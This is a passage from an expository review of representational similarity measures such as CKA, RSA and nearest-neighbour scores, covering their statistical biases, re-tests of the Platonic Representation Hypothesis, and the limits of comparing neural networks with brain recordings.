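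The usual correction for having few inputs, based on work by Song and colleagues (2012), removes the diagonal entries and adjusts the remaining sums. With this correction, unrelated random data score zero on average. Chun and colleagues showed that the corrected score can still be much too low for related data.

The error arises when researchers record only some of the neurons in a region. CKA's denominator compares each recording with itself, so it multiplies every neuron's activity by its own. This makes a small sample of neurons look more self-similar than the whole population would, and the inflated denominator lowers the score. If the recordings contain p and q neurons, the true CKA is multiplied by roughly

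1 / √((1 + (γ_X − 1)/p)(1 + (γ_Y − 1)/q))

where γ is the participation ratio of the full population. Suppose two populations are identical and use 300 directions equally. If we record 200 neurons from each, a true CKA of 1 appears as 0.40. Showing more images doesn't help, because the problem is the number of neurons.

Chun and colleagues' estimator also leaves out the terms that pair a neuron with itself. They tested it on recordings from three visual areas of two monkeys viewing 20,000 photographs. First, they split the electrodes in one area of one animal into two groups. The true CKA between such groups is 1 on average. The older estimators gave values well below 1 that varied with the number of electrodes, while the new one stayed close to 1 even with few.

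With the same estimator, the CKA between the two animals was about 0.6 for V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex. Recording too few neurons is therefore not the only reason for the drop.

The correction can also reverse a conclusion. Chun and colleagues tested whether a brain area separates categories of object by comparing its responses to one category with its responses to another. A low CKA suggests separation. The older estimator gave low scores for V1, which suggested that V1 separated the categories. The corrected scores were close to 1, which fits the view that V1 responds mainly to simple visual features. The new estimator is still slightly biased because it divides one estimate by another, but the remaining bias was much smaller than the bias the correction removed.

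### Noise in the training data

Noise in the training data can also make hidden states differ. The score may then be accurate, but a low value doesn't mean that the networks were learning different things.

Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied pairs of two-layer linear networks. Both networks in a pair learned the same rule, y = w·x + noise, but from separate sets of examples. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let S be the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the rule's weights divided by the variance of the noise. The correlation between the input directions that the two networks learn is

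- S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1
- αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

For inputs with 200 dimensions and S = 1, the correlation is 0.17 with 100 examples, 0.09 with 220, 0.50 with 400 and 0.80 with 1,000. With 400 examples, raising S to 10 increases the correlation from 0.50 to 0.91.

The correlation falls to zero at 200 examples, where each network has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including its noise. Since the two training sets contain different noise, the networks learn very different weights. With more examples, the noise averages out.

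The formula assumes that the two training sets have the same principal directions, but simulations of nonlinear networks and of classifiers trained on real data showed the same pattern. In the classifiers, wrong labels acted like noise. Umar and Laio measured alignment by how close a point's nearest neighbour in one network is to that point in the other, so the pattern is not specific to CKA. They also found that networks that did better on new data were not always more alike. Two low scores can therefore have different causes, and researchers who compare networks trained on different amounts of data should expect the scores to differ because of the amount of data alone.

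### The choice of what to compare

Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much a result depends on the inputs and how much on the measure. They used vowels as inputs because the correct arrangement of vowels is known independently of any network. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which standard signal processing can recover from a recording, place each vowel on a plane.

They scored 27 representations of speech in 15 languages by how closely the distances between vowels matched their distances on this plane. Pre-trained speech and audio models had a median RSA score of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for simple spectral features that involve no learning. The question was how much this small gap depended on the analyst's choices.

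In English, the gap was 0.0545, but the gaps from two random sets of five vowels differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the gap itself. Using all 28 vowels instead of five changed the average gap by only 0.005. Limiting the draws to sets as widely spread as those in real languages removed only about a fifth of the variation between sets.

Other routine decisions changed the results. Merging the 28 English vowels into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03, so the coarser categories hid differences between models. In Polish, discarding short vowels changed the gap from −0.047 to −0.002. Models with many layers had an advantage because the analyst could report the best layer. This selection accounted for 46% of the reported margin over the baselines.

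By comparison, RSA, CKA and Procrustes gave similar estimates of the gap, at 9.4%, 8.7% and 6.7% of the distance between an untrained network's score and a perfect score on the same measure. Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that what we compare matters more than how we compare it. This holds for the size of the gap, but their results on rankings support it less strongly. The table gives rank correlations between two rankings of the English results.

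| What differs between the two rankings | All 27 representations | 16 representations, without untrained and other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Two random sets of 14 vowels | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| RSA or Procrustes | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Two random sets of 5 vowels | 0.54 | 0.31 |

With 14 vowels, changing the measure altered the ranking more than changing the vowels did. The choice of vowels mattered more only when the set was very small. These figures come from one domain, and those for random sets come from one language, so other studies can't use them as corrections. They still show that researchers need to report exactly which inputs they used, because the number of inputs alone is a poor guide to how much the result might have changed with different ones.

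### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis as a test case

All these problems affect the best-known claim that rests on similarity scores, the hypothesis that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offered two main pieces of evidence. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more similar to vision models, although the language models had not been trained on images.

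For the second result, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models. They measured similarity by mutual nearest neighbours. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten closest images in the vision model and the ten closest captions in the language model, then calculated what share of the neighbours matched. The highest score was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences.

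More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, and both properties can raise a score. Width raises the chance level of CKA, as the random data showed. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and a larger number of comparisons gives chance more opportunities to produce a high one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both:

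1. Compare all pairs of layers and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same order for every layer, and find the highest score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the threshold c that only about 5% of these scores exceed.
4. Report (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c.

With only four drawings, this procedure could never detect a similarity to Network 1. A third of the shuffles give a CKA of 1, so c is 1, and even an exact copy of Network 1 can't score higher.

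Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using the original images and captions. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

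### Did the correction remove too much?

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction may have removed the trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA is highest for layers whose hidden states use many directions, which aren't necessarily the layers with the highest real score. Taking the maximum can therefore subtract one layer's chance level from another layer's score.

For example, suppose the highest CKA rises from 0.50 for a small model to 0.55 for a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.35 because of a single layer in the large model. The corrected score then falls from 0.38 to 0.31. Something similar happened in the LLaMA-1 family of models, where the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. It is therefore still an open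 question whether overall geometry converges.

Mutual nearest neighbours largely avoids this problem. Its chance level is k/(N − 1) for every pair of layers, where k is the number of neighbours and N is the number of items, so width has no effect on it. But the score still depends on the number of items.

### Ten neighbours among 1,024 or 15 million

A similarity score based on nearest neighbours can depend on how many candidates are searched. The ten images nearest to a given image in a set of 1,024 may have little in common with it, because a small set may contain no close matches. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. The similarity score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million.

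The score fell much less for two models of the same kind. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score between vision and language models was stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. Vision and language models therefore agree about broad groups of items but much less about which items within a group are most alike.

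Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to scale, because keeping k at ten in a larger collection tests finer distinctions. This explanation is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion. Identical models would score 1 at every scale, so the fall is evidence against a single shared representation, though not evidence that the agreement in the smaller collection was accidental.

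Koepke and colleagues also tested whether newer language models continue the original trend. Similarity to the vision model levelled off as scores for reasoning and knowledge rose, but the trend partly continued when they used two measures of capability closer to ordinary text prediction. The answer to whether more capable models converge therefore depends on the test of capability as well as the measure of similarity.

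Captions leave out much of what an image contains, which could explain the disagreement. Huh and colleagues found that longer captions increased the similarity. Koepke and colleagues found the same, but only up to 100 to 250 words. With longer captions, the score between vision and language models remained at 51% to 58% of the score between vision models for RSA, and 83% to 92% for CKA. Three principal components carried 80% of CKA's weight, so CKA mostly reflected the broad arrangement on which the models agreed.

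### Relations or distances?

Unlike CKA, mutual nearest neighbours considers only nearby items and ignores the exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences. It uses a counterpart to mutual nearest neighbours that covers the whole set, counting the links that two models' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest network of links that connects all the items.

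After the same correction for chance, this overlap also increased with capability, which seemed to show that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. You and colleagues then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight if the two models disagreed about its length. At a setting where a 10% difference in length cuts the weight to about 0.39, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. Stricter settings also flattened the trend with capability. So agreement about which items are related increases with capability, but agreement about how far apart they are is much weaker.

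The claim about the whole set is weaker. Every minimum spanning tree must contain the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links the models' trees shared. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs, but much of that agreement follows from this overlap.

A similarity score between language models can depend heavily on which pairs of sentences are included. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models using a version of RSA that can focus on nearby sentences. The score was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 when they kept only the nearest 0.5%. Some of this drop may be statistical, since the same amount of noise lowers a correlation more when the distances cover a narrow range.

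This doesn't contradict the Aristotelian hypothesis, because the studies asked different questions. Gröger and colleagues asked which kind of agreement grows as models become more capable, while Wu and Khosla asked which kind is stronger in a given pair. The neighbourhoods also differed in size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still about 1% of the set, which Koepke and colleagues consider coarse.

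The score also depended on the choice of sentences. The average RSA score was 0.48 across a varied set, 0.33 among sentences with the same grammatical form but different content, and 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning.

After the re-tests, there is still evidence that vision and language models place items in similar broad neighbourhoods, and that this similarity grows with capability among the models first tested. The re-tests don't support the stronger claim that models are approaching the same distances between all items. None of them tested whether the models compute in the same way.

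### Tests of the measures themselves

Researchers can't easily check a similarity score, because they rarely know how similar two networks are. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity through Statistical Testing*, proposed checking it against changes with known effects. A good measure should respond much more to changes that alter what a network can do, such as deleting principal components that a readout needs, than to changes that don't, such as a new random seed.

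CKA could miss deletions that harmed performance, while CCA responded too strongly to the random seed. Procrustes distance was the most consistent, although in some settings every measure did badly.

The ReSi benchmark, which Klabunde and colleagues published in 2025, extended this approach to six tests on networks for images, language and graphs. Two of the tests check whether networks with similar hidden states also give similar outputs. The others use networks with differences that the researchers created, for example by training some on random labels or on images with a misleading shortcut. No measure was best across all tests and types of network.

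*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo et al., 2024) tested eight similarity measures against the behaviour of vision models. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance were among the best at matching differences in behaviour and at separating trained networks from untrained ones. Linear predictivity, which is popular in neuroscience, did only moderately well.

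CKA's good result here is consistent with its failure in the earlier test because CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance. Training changes those directions, whereas deleting small components barely affects the score.

No measure can do best on every test, because the tests differ in which changes should affect the score. CCA's score of 1 for Networks 1 and 3 would be right for a test of what linear readouts can recover, but a test of which drawings are closest together would need a measure that is sensitive to the difference between the networks, such as CKA. Shi and colleagues describe a similar conflict between CKA and mutual nearest neighbours. If one network's distances are a curved but always increasing function of another's, the neighbours match exactly while CKA can fall close to zero.

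A test may also detect only one kind of error. The usual correction for having few inputs passes the test on unrelated random data, where the true CKA is zero. Chun and colleagues point out that this test couldn't have revealed the error from missing neurons, because that error multiplies the true score and so leaves a score of zero unchanged.

### What counts as a high score?

To test what a high similarity score guarantees, Cloos, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, repeatedly adjusted artificial data to make it score as more similar to neural recordings from monkeys. With CKA and linear regression, the data could reach high scores before a linear readout could recover the task-relevant variables from it. The optimisation first reproduced the recording's largest principal component, and the smaller components added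 little to these scores. Procrustes was stricter, and a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score but not the reverse.

The same thing happened with Network 3. Its CKA with a network that encodes only shape, not colour, was 0.99, and their normalised Procrustes similarity was also high, at 0.95. As in Davari et al.'s experiment, optimisation changed the score without a matching change in what the hidden states could be used for.

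A fixed threshold such as 0.9 therefore can't separate good scores from bad ones. Khaous and Wisniewski instead compared each score with reference scores. On their vowel test, untrained networks had a median RSA score of 0.50, and a vision model never trained on sound had 0.33. The spectral features' score of 0.85 is high compared with the vision model's, but below the pre-trained models' 0.90.

The upper reference point is just as important. A CKA of 0.3 would be low for two halves of one monkey's inferior temporal cortex, where the true value is 1, but Chun and colleagues found a CKA of about 0.3 between the two monkeys.

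## What do comparisons between brains and models establish?

Comparing a network with a brain takes more preparation than comparing two networks, because brain recordings are incomplete and noisy. xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?* gives the classic recipe, and studies now usually add a correction for noise and a ranking:

1. Show the same photographs to a network and to a person or animal.
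2. Put the network's hidden states in a table X and the brain's responses in a table Y, with one row per photograph.
3. Fit a linear map from X to Y on some photographs and test its predictions on others, or use RSA to correlate the two systems' distances.
4. Divide the score by a noise ceiling, the highest score that a perfect model could get with such noisy recordings.
5. Repeat this for other networks and rank them.

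The noise ceiling depends on how often each photograph appeared. Suppose the repeatable part of a neuron's response has variance S, each recording adds independent noise with variance N, and the experimenter averages n recordings per photograph. A perfect model's predictions would then correlate with the data at

√(S / (S + N/n))

If the signal variance S equals the noise variance N, the noise ceiling is 0.71 for one recording and 0.95 for an average of ten. A model that correlates 0.60 with single recordings then has a corrected score of 0.60/0.71, or 0.85. If researchers underestimate the ceiling, every model's corrected score is too high. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) examines this problem.

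Two groups made this kind of comparison famous in 2014. According to xcorr, Yamins, DiCarlo and colleagues used linear regression on recordings from single neurons, while Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used RSA on brain scans. Both found that networks trained to recognise objects resembled the ventral visual stream, even though their training included no brain data.

### Brain-Score

Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues turned such comparisons into a public ranking in 2018. In their preprint, *Brain-Score*, they described networks as "mechanistic hypotheses of the brain's network" and conceded that the scoring system was far from complete. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (2020), Schrimpf and colleagues argued for combining many laboratories' experiments, so that models would have to explain whole domains such as vision or language.

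For vision, Brain-Score combines behavioural tests with tests of how well a model predicts neural activity in V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), successive stages of the ventral stream (*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, 2026). One IT test uses recordings from 168 sites in macaques that viewed 3,200 images. It reduces the network's units to 25 weighted sums, then uses those sums to predict the recorded activity. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), the top model on the neural ranking is a vision transformer with 86 million parameters.

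The platform is still active. MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* describes it as an open-source project, developed by MIT and the Swiss university EPFL, that covers dozens of experimental datasets and now also tests language models. Good First Issue's *brain-score repositories*, which lists the project's code, reports more than 100 benchmarks and dates the latest update to June 2026.

Ranking models by a single score hides how much the tests disagree. In *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024), Ahlert, Klein and colleagues examined 80 models' scores on 69 measures and found an average correlation between the measures of only 0.198. Brain-Score's overall score is a plain average, and behaviour accounted for 95% of its variance, compared with about a third for neural predictivity. In The Transmitter, Williams argues against ranking models on a single leaderboard and recommends reporting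 several measures.

### What raises the scores?

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) tested more than 600 image networks on eight datasets, including electrode recordings from macaques and fMRI, EEG and MEG recordings from humans. Each score was the correlation between a linear map's predictions and the recorded responses to new images, divided by the noise ceiling.

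More training images, more computation and larger networks all raised the scores, but with diminishing returns. The curves had the form

score = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

where X is the amount of training, E is the plateau, and A, λ and α are fitted constants. Architecture mattered most when training was limited. CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections inspired by the visual cortex, did well after little training, while vision transformers lagged. With more training the gap narrowed, and some transformers overtook it.

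Training one small vision transformer partly on brain data raised its average score slightly, from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at classifying images fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

The largest gains came from using more brain data to fit the linear map, which doesn't change the network. For four of the human datasets, the fitted curves level off at a perfect score of 1, although this extrapolates well beyond the data. A higher score can therefore come from a better estimate of the map rather than a more brain-like network.

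With all the available data, the linear map scored 0.80 on a macaque dataset and 0.25 on the weakest EEG dataset. Squaring these scores gives the share of explainable (non-noise) variance that the map predicts, roughly 64% and 6%. The scores measure how much of the brain's response a linear readout can recover from the network, but not the reverse. Gokce and colleagues state that better prediction alone doesn't establish that the mechanisms correspond.

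### Two routes through the cortex

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, used similarity to study how information moves between brain regions. Their main data came from eight people who looked at photographs of natural scenes in a high-resolution scanner. The researchers divided the cortex into 180 regions per hemisphere and made a table of distances between scenes for each region. They then built a map:

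1. They correlated the tables of different regions across different people.
2. Among the 30 regions on which people agreed most, they kept the strongest links by combining three minimum spanning trees.
3. They found the layer depth at which vision models best matched each region.
4. Where two linked regions reliably differed in depth, they drew an arrow from the region that matched shallower layers to the one that matched deeper layers.

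The map splits after the early visual cortex into a branch leading to ventral regions, known for processing scene layout, and a branch leading to lateral regions, which respond to people and animals. In the lateral regions, the strongest shared component separated scenes with living things from scenes without them. Removing each area's strongest component reduced the agreement between people by 30% in the lateral regions, 8% in the early visual cortex and 4% in the ventral regions. Language models given captions of the scenes mainly matched the lateral regions.

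These results support the idea that the two groups of regions emphasise different features of a scene, but they don't show that signals travel along the arrows. RSA gives the same score in both directions, so the arrows' direction comes entirely from the order of the vision models' layers. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla say this ordering is not anatomical and doesn't imply causal direction.

The links reveal little about how signals flow. Suppose three regions respond to the drawings with (a, b), (3a, b) and (a, 3b), where a is shape and b is colour. With squared Euclidean distances, the (a, b) region has an RSA score of 0.59 with each of the others, which score −0.32 with each other. A minimum spanning tree would therefore link (a, b) to both. The tree would be the same whether (a, b) fed the other two, signals ran from (3a, b) through (a, b) to (a, 3b), or each region got its input separately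 from the eyes.

The map also depends on the photographs. The two routes reappeared in a second dataset with similar scenes, but not in a third that showed mainly single objects. The lateral branch weakened when the researchers left out scenes with people or animals. The brain's wiring presumably doesn't change with the photographs, so the map shows which regions respond alike to a particular set of images, rather than fixed connections between regions.

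### Different models, similar scores

Storrs and colleagues reported in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021) that many kinds of network predicted the brain well once researchers had trained them and fitted them to the brain data. A high score is therefore not good evidence that the brain works like one of these kinds of network rather than another.

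*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with newer models. The study compared 47 image and video models with scans of ten people watching three-second clips. A model counted as equivalent to the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval. Most brain regions had several models equivalent to the best. V-JEPA 2, a family of models trained on video without labels, scored highest overall. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and a model trained to recover three-dimensional structure scored almost as high. With only ten people, the intervals may be too wide to reveal small differences, so a tie doesn't prove that two models match the brain equally well.

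Conversely, networks with the same function can get different scores. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* describes changing a network's weights while keeping its function fixed. This moved its IT score up or down by as much as switching to another architecture would. Braun and colleagues' linear networks had already shown that weights can change without changing the function, and here such changes affect a ranking that researchers use to decide which architectures are most brain-like.

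### Would the right model win?

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether a good fit identifies the right model when the answer is known. They used a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. For a network with hidden states X, they fitted a weight table W and computed the similarity of every pair of pictures, S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ. The probability that picture i is the odd one out is then

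exp(Sⱼₖ/T) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ/T) + exp(Sᵢₖ/T) + exp(Sⱼₖ/T)]

so i is a likely choice if the other two pictures, j and k, are similar. The setting T controls how random the choices are. The test had four steps:

1. Fit each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices.
2. Use one fitted network to generate artificial choices that are as variable as people's.
3. Fit all 20 networks to the artificial choices from scratch.
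4. Check whether the network that generated the choices predicts new ones best.

The procedure identified the network that had generated the data less than half the time with 100,000 training choices, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. The errors were systematic, and the procedure often selected a version of CLIP when another network had generated the data.

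The example networks show why a flexible map causes this. Networks 1, 2 and 3 differ only by invertible linear maps. If W can be any table, each network can reproduce the others' similarities exactly, so no amount of data would let a researcher tell them apart. If the researcher doesn't fit W, they can distinguish Network 3 from the other two, but Networks 1 and 2 still look the same. Avitan and Golan found that stricter maps identified the right network more often but predicted human choices less well.

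These simulations used behaviour, and Avitan and Golan warn that the results don't show how serious the problem is for neural recordings. Avitan and Golan also describe a test by Han and colleagues (2023), who used one network's activity in place of brain recordings. CKA ranked the right architecture first when it was among the candidates, and linear regression identified most architectures but not all. However, the test had no measurement noise, and in studies of real brains, none of the candidate models has the brain's architecture.

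### Can dimensionality explain good predictions?

A linear map can predict more from a network whose hidden states vary in many directions. For example, a network with the hidden state (a, b, ab) can perfectly predict all four example networks and any other neuron's average response to each of the four drawings. Its success would therefore be little evidence that the brain uses the same three features.

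Testing the map on new images reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a network with many features is more likely to include some that happen to be useful. Avitan and Golan cite studies that link higher effective dimensionality to better predictions of activity in the visual cortex, and others that dispute the link. In their simulations, networks with higher dimensionality after fitting were harder to identify as the source of the data. Limiting every network to 500 principal components didn't improve identification, so the number of fitted weights alone can't explain the identification errors.

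One remedy is to also predict the model's features from the neurons, which should work poorly for any features the brain lacks. MIT Quest's page lists a 2026 paper by Muzellec and Kar on such two-way comparisons.

### Does RSA identify a mechanism?

Grujičić's *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* argues on philosophical grounds against inferring a mechanism from a similarity score. The paper uses an account in which a model explains a mechanism if its variables correspond to the mechanism's parts and the dependencies between them correspond to causal relations between the parts. Grujičić argues that RSA leaves this correspondence open in two ways.

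Choosing a distance measure means assuming something about the mechanism. Suppose three neurons respond to a face with 1, 2 and 3 spikes, and to a house with 2, 4 and 6. The correlation distance is 0, while the Euclidean distance is 3.7. The right measure depends on whether later regions use the overall strength of the response, which researchers rarely test.

The choice of distance measure can change a scientific conclusion. Ramírez and colleagues (2014) scanned a face-selective brain region while people viewed faces turned to different angles. They tested whether each neuron prefers a single angle or responds alike to mirror-image angles, such as 45° left and 45° right. The data favoured the single-angle hypothesis under the correlation distance, but didn't distinguish between the two hypotheses under the Euclidean distance.

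RSA also doesn't show which image properties produce the distances. Geirhos and colleagues found that some image networks rely on texture where people rely on shape, yet Storrs and colleagues found that networks of these types were equally similar to human IT. Grujičić explains this by the mimic effect, which Dujmović and colleagues described: objects with similar textures often have similar shapes too.

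Grujičić also argues that current networks don't even show how object recognition could work in the brain, because engineers choose their architectures with little theory about how neurons represent objects. This step is less convincing because a network that recognises objects provides one possible method, which researchers can study through interventions. Grujičić sets intervention-based comparisons aside but calls intervening on neural populations the gold standard. The argument is therefore strongest against similarity scores used alone.

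### Using other brains as the standard

One reply to these objections is to compare a model with a brain only as strictly as we can compare two brains. Feather and colleagues (2025) call this the NeuroAI Turing Test, which a model passes if it resembles a brain as closely as another individual's brain does. Thobani and colleagues use inter-animal transforms for a related purpose, to find maps that are specific enough to be informative but not impossibly strict.

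Höfling and colleagues applied the test to people. The best models matched or beat the agreement between pairs of people in almost every region when compared using linear prediction, but not when compared using RSA.

A model can predict a person's brain recording better than another person's recording does, because recordings are noisy and the model's output isn't. Suppose everyone has the same underlying response, with variance 1, and each recording adds independent noise with variance 3. Two people's recordings then correlate at 0.25, while a perfect model correlates with either one at 0.5. Averaging nine people's recordings to predict a tenth person's raises the correlation between brains to 0.43. Höfling and colleagues suggest that such an average may be a more meaningful target for models than another individual's recording.

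They also propose a stricter test, alignment pattern analysis. It scores a model layer against every visual region, not just the one it is supposed to match, and correlates these scores with those of another person's brain region. Suppose one brain region holds only shape and another only colour. A model layer with the hidden state (a, b), where a is shape and b is colour, predicts both regions perfectly, but another person's shape region could not predict the colour region perfectly.

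Every model fell short of the agreement between people on this test. The V-JEPA models, which had the highest ordinary prediction scores, dropped out for most regions. The test comes closer to answering the feature question than ordinary prediction does, because it can penalize a model for extra features. Marvi and colleagues also address that question by looking for groups of images that drive the same sparse component.

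### Stimuli and behaviour that separate models

Better stimuli can also break ties between models. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing images on which the candidate models disagree, instead of adding more images of the same kind. If two models make the same prediction for a photograph, the brain's response to it can't show which model is better. The Kempner Institute's experiment with monkeys, mentioned at the start, broke such a tie with images made to control neurons.

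Grujičić suggests checking similarity measures against behaviour by giving several networks unusual images, such as silhouettes, and seeing whether networks with similar hidden states also make similar errors. If they don't, the measure probably misses what matters for recognition. A stricter test could require a model to match both the brain's activity and the animal's errors. Brain-Score's average doesn't require both, since a model with 0.9 for activity and 0.1 for behaviour gets the same average as one with 0.5 for each.

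### Why routing is hardest to reach in a brain

Even a model that matches both activity and behaviour could use its hidden states differently from the brain. In an artificial network, researchers can read the decoder's weights or replace a hidden state and run the decoder again. No one knows the corresponding weights in a brain, where the decoder is everything between the recorded region and the muscles.

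The available outputs are also very limited. An animal that chooses among ten categories reveals at most 3.3 bits per trial, while activity in the recorded region may vary in hundreds of directions. Many different decoders of that activity would produce the same choices. Signals can bypass the recorded region, so a correct choice doesn't show that the animal used the information recorded there.

Interventions could narrow down the possibilities, but most act on many neurons at once. Choosing the stimulus is easier. xcorr describes work by Tuckute and colleagues, who used a language model to predict which sentences would strongly activate the brain's language network. Such an experiment tests how the input affects the recorded region, but not what later regions do with the response.

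xcorr proposes a more direct test of routing: damage part of a network and check whether the effect predicts what happens when the corresponding part of a brain is damaged. No such score existed when xcorr proposed it. To build one, researchers would first have to decide which of the network's units correspond to the damaged neurons, and a linear map that mixes all the units doesn't settle that.
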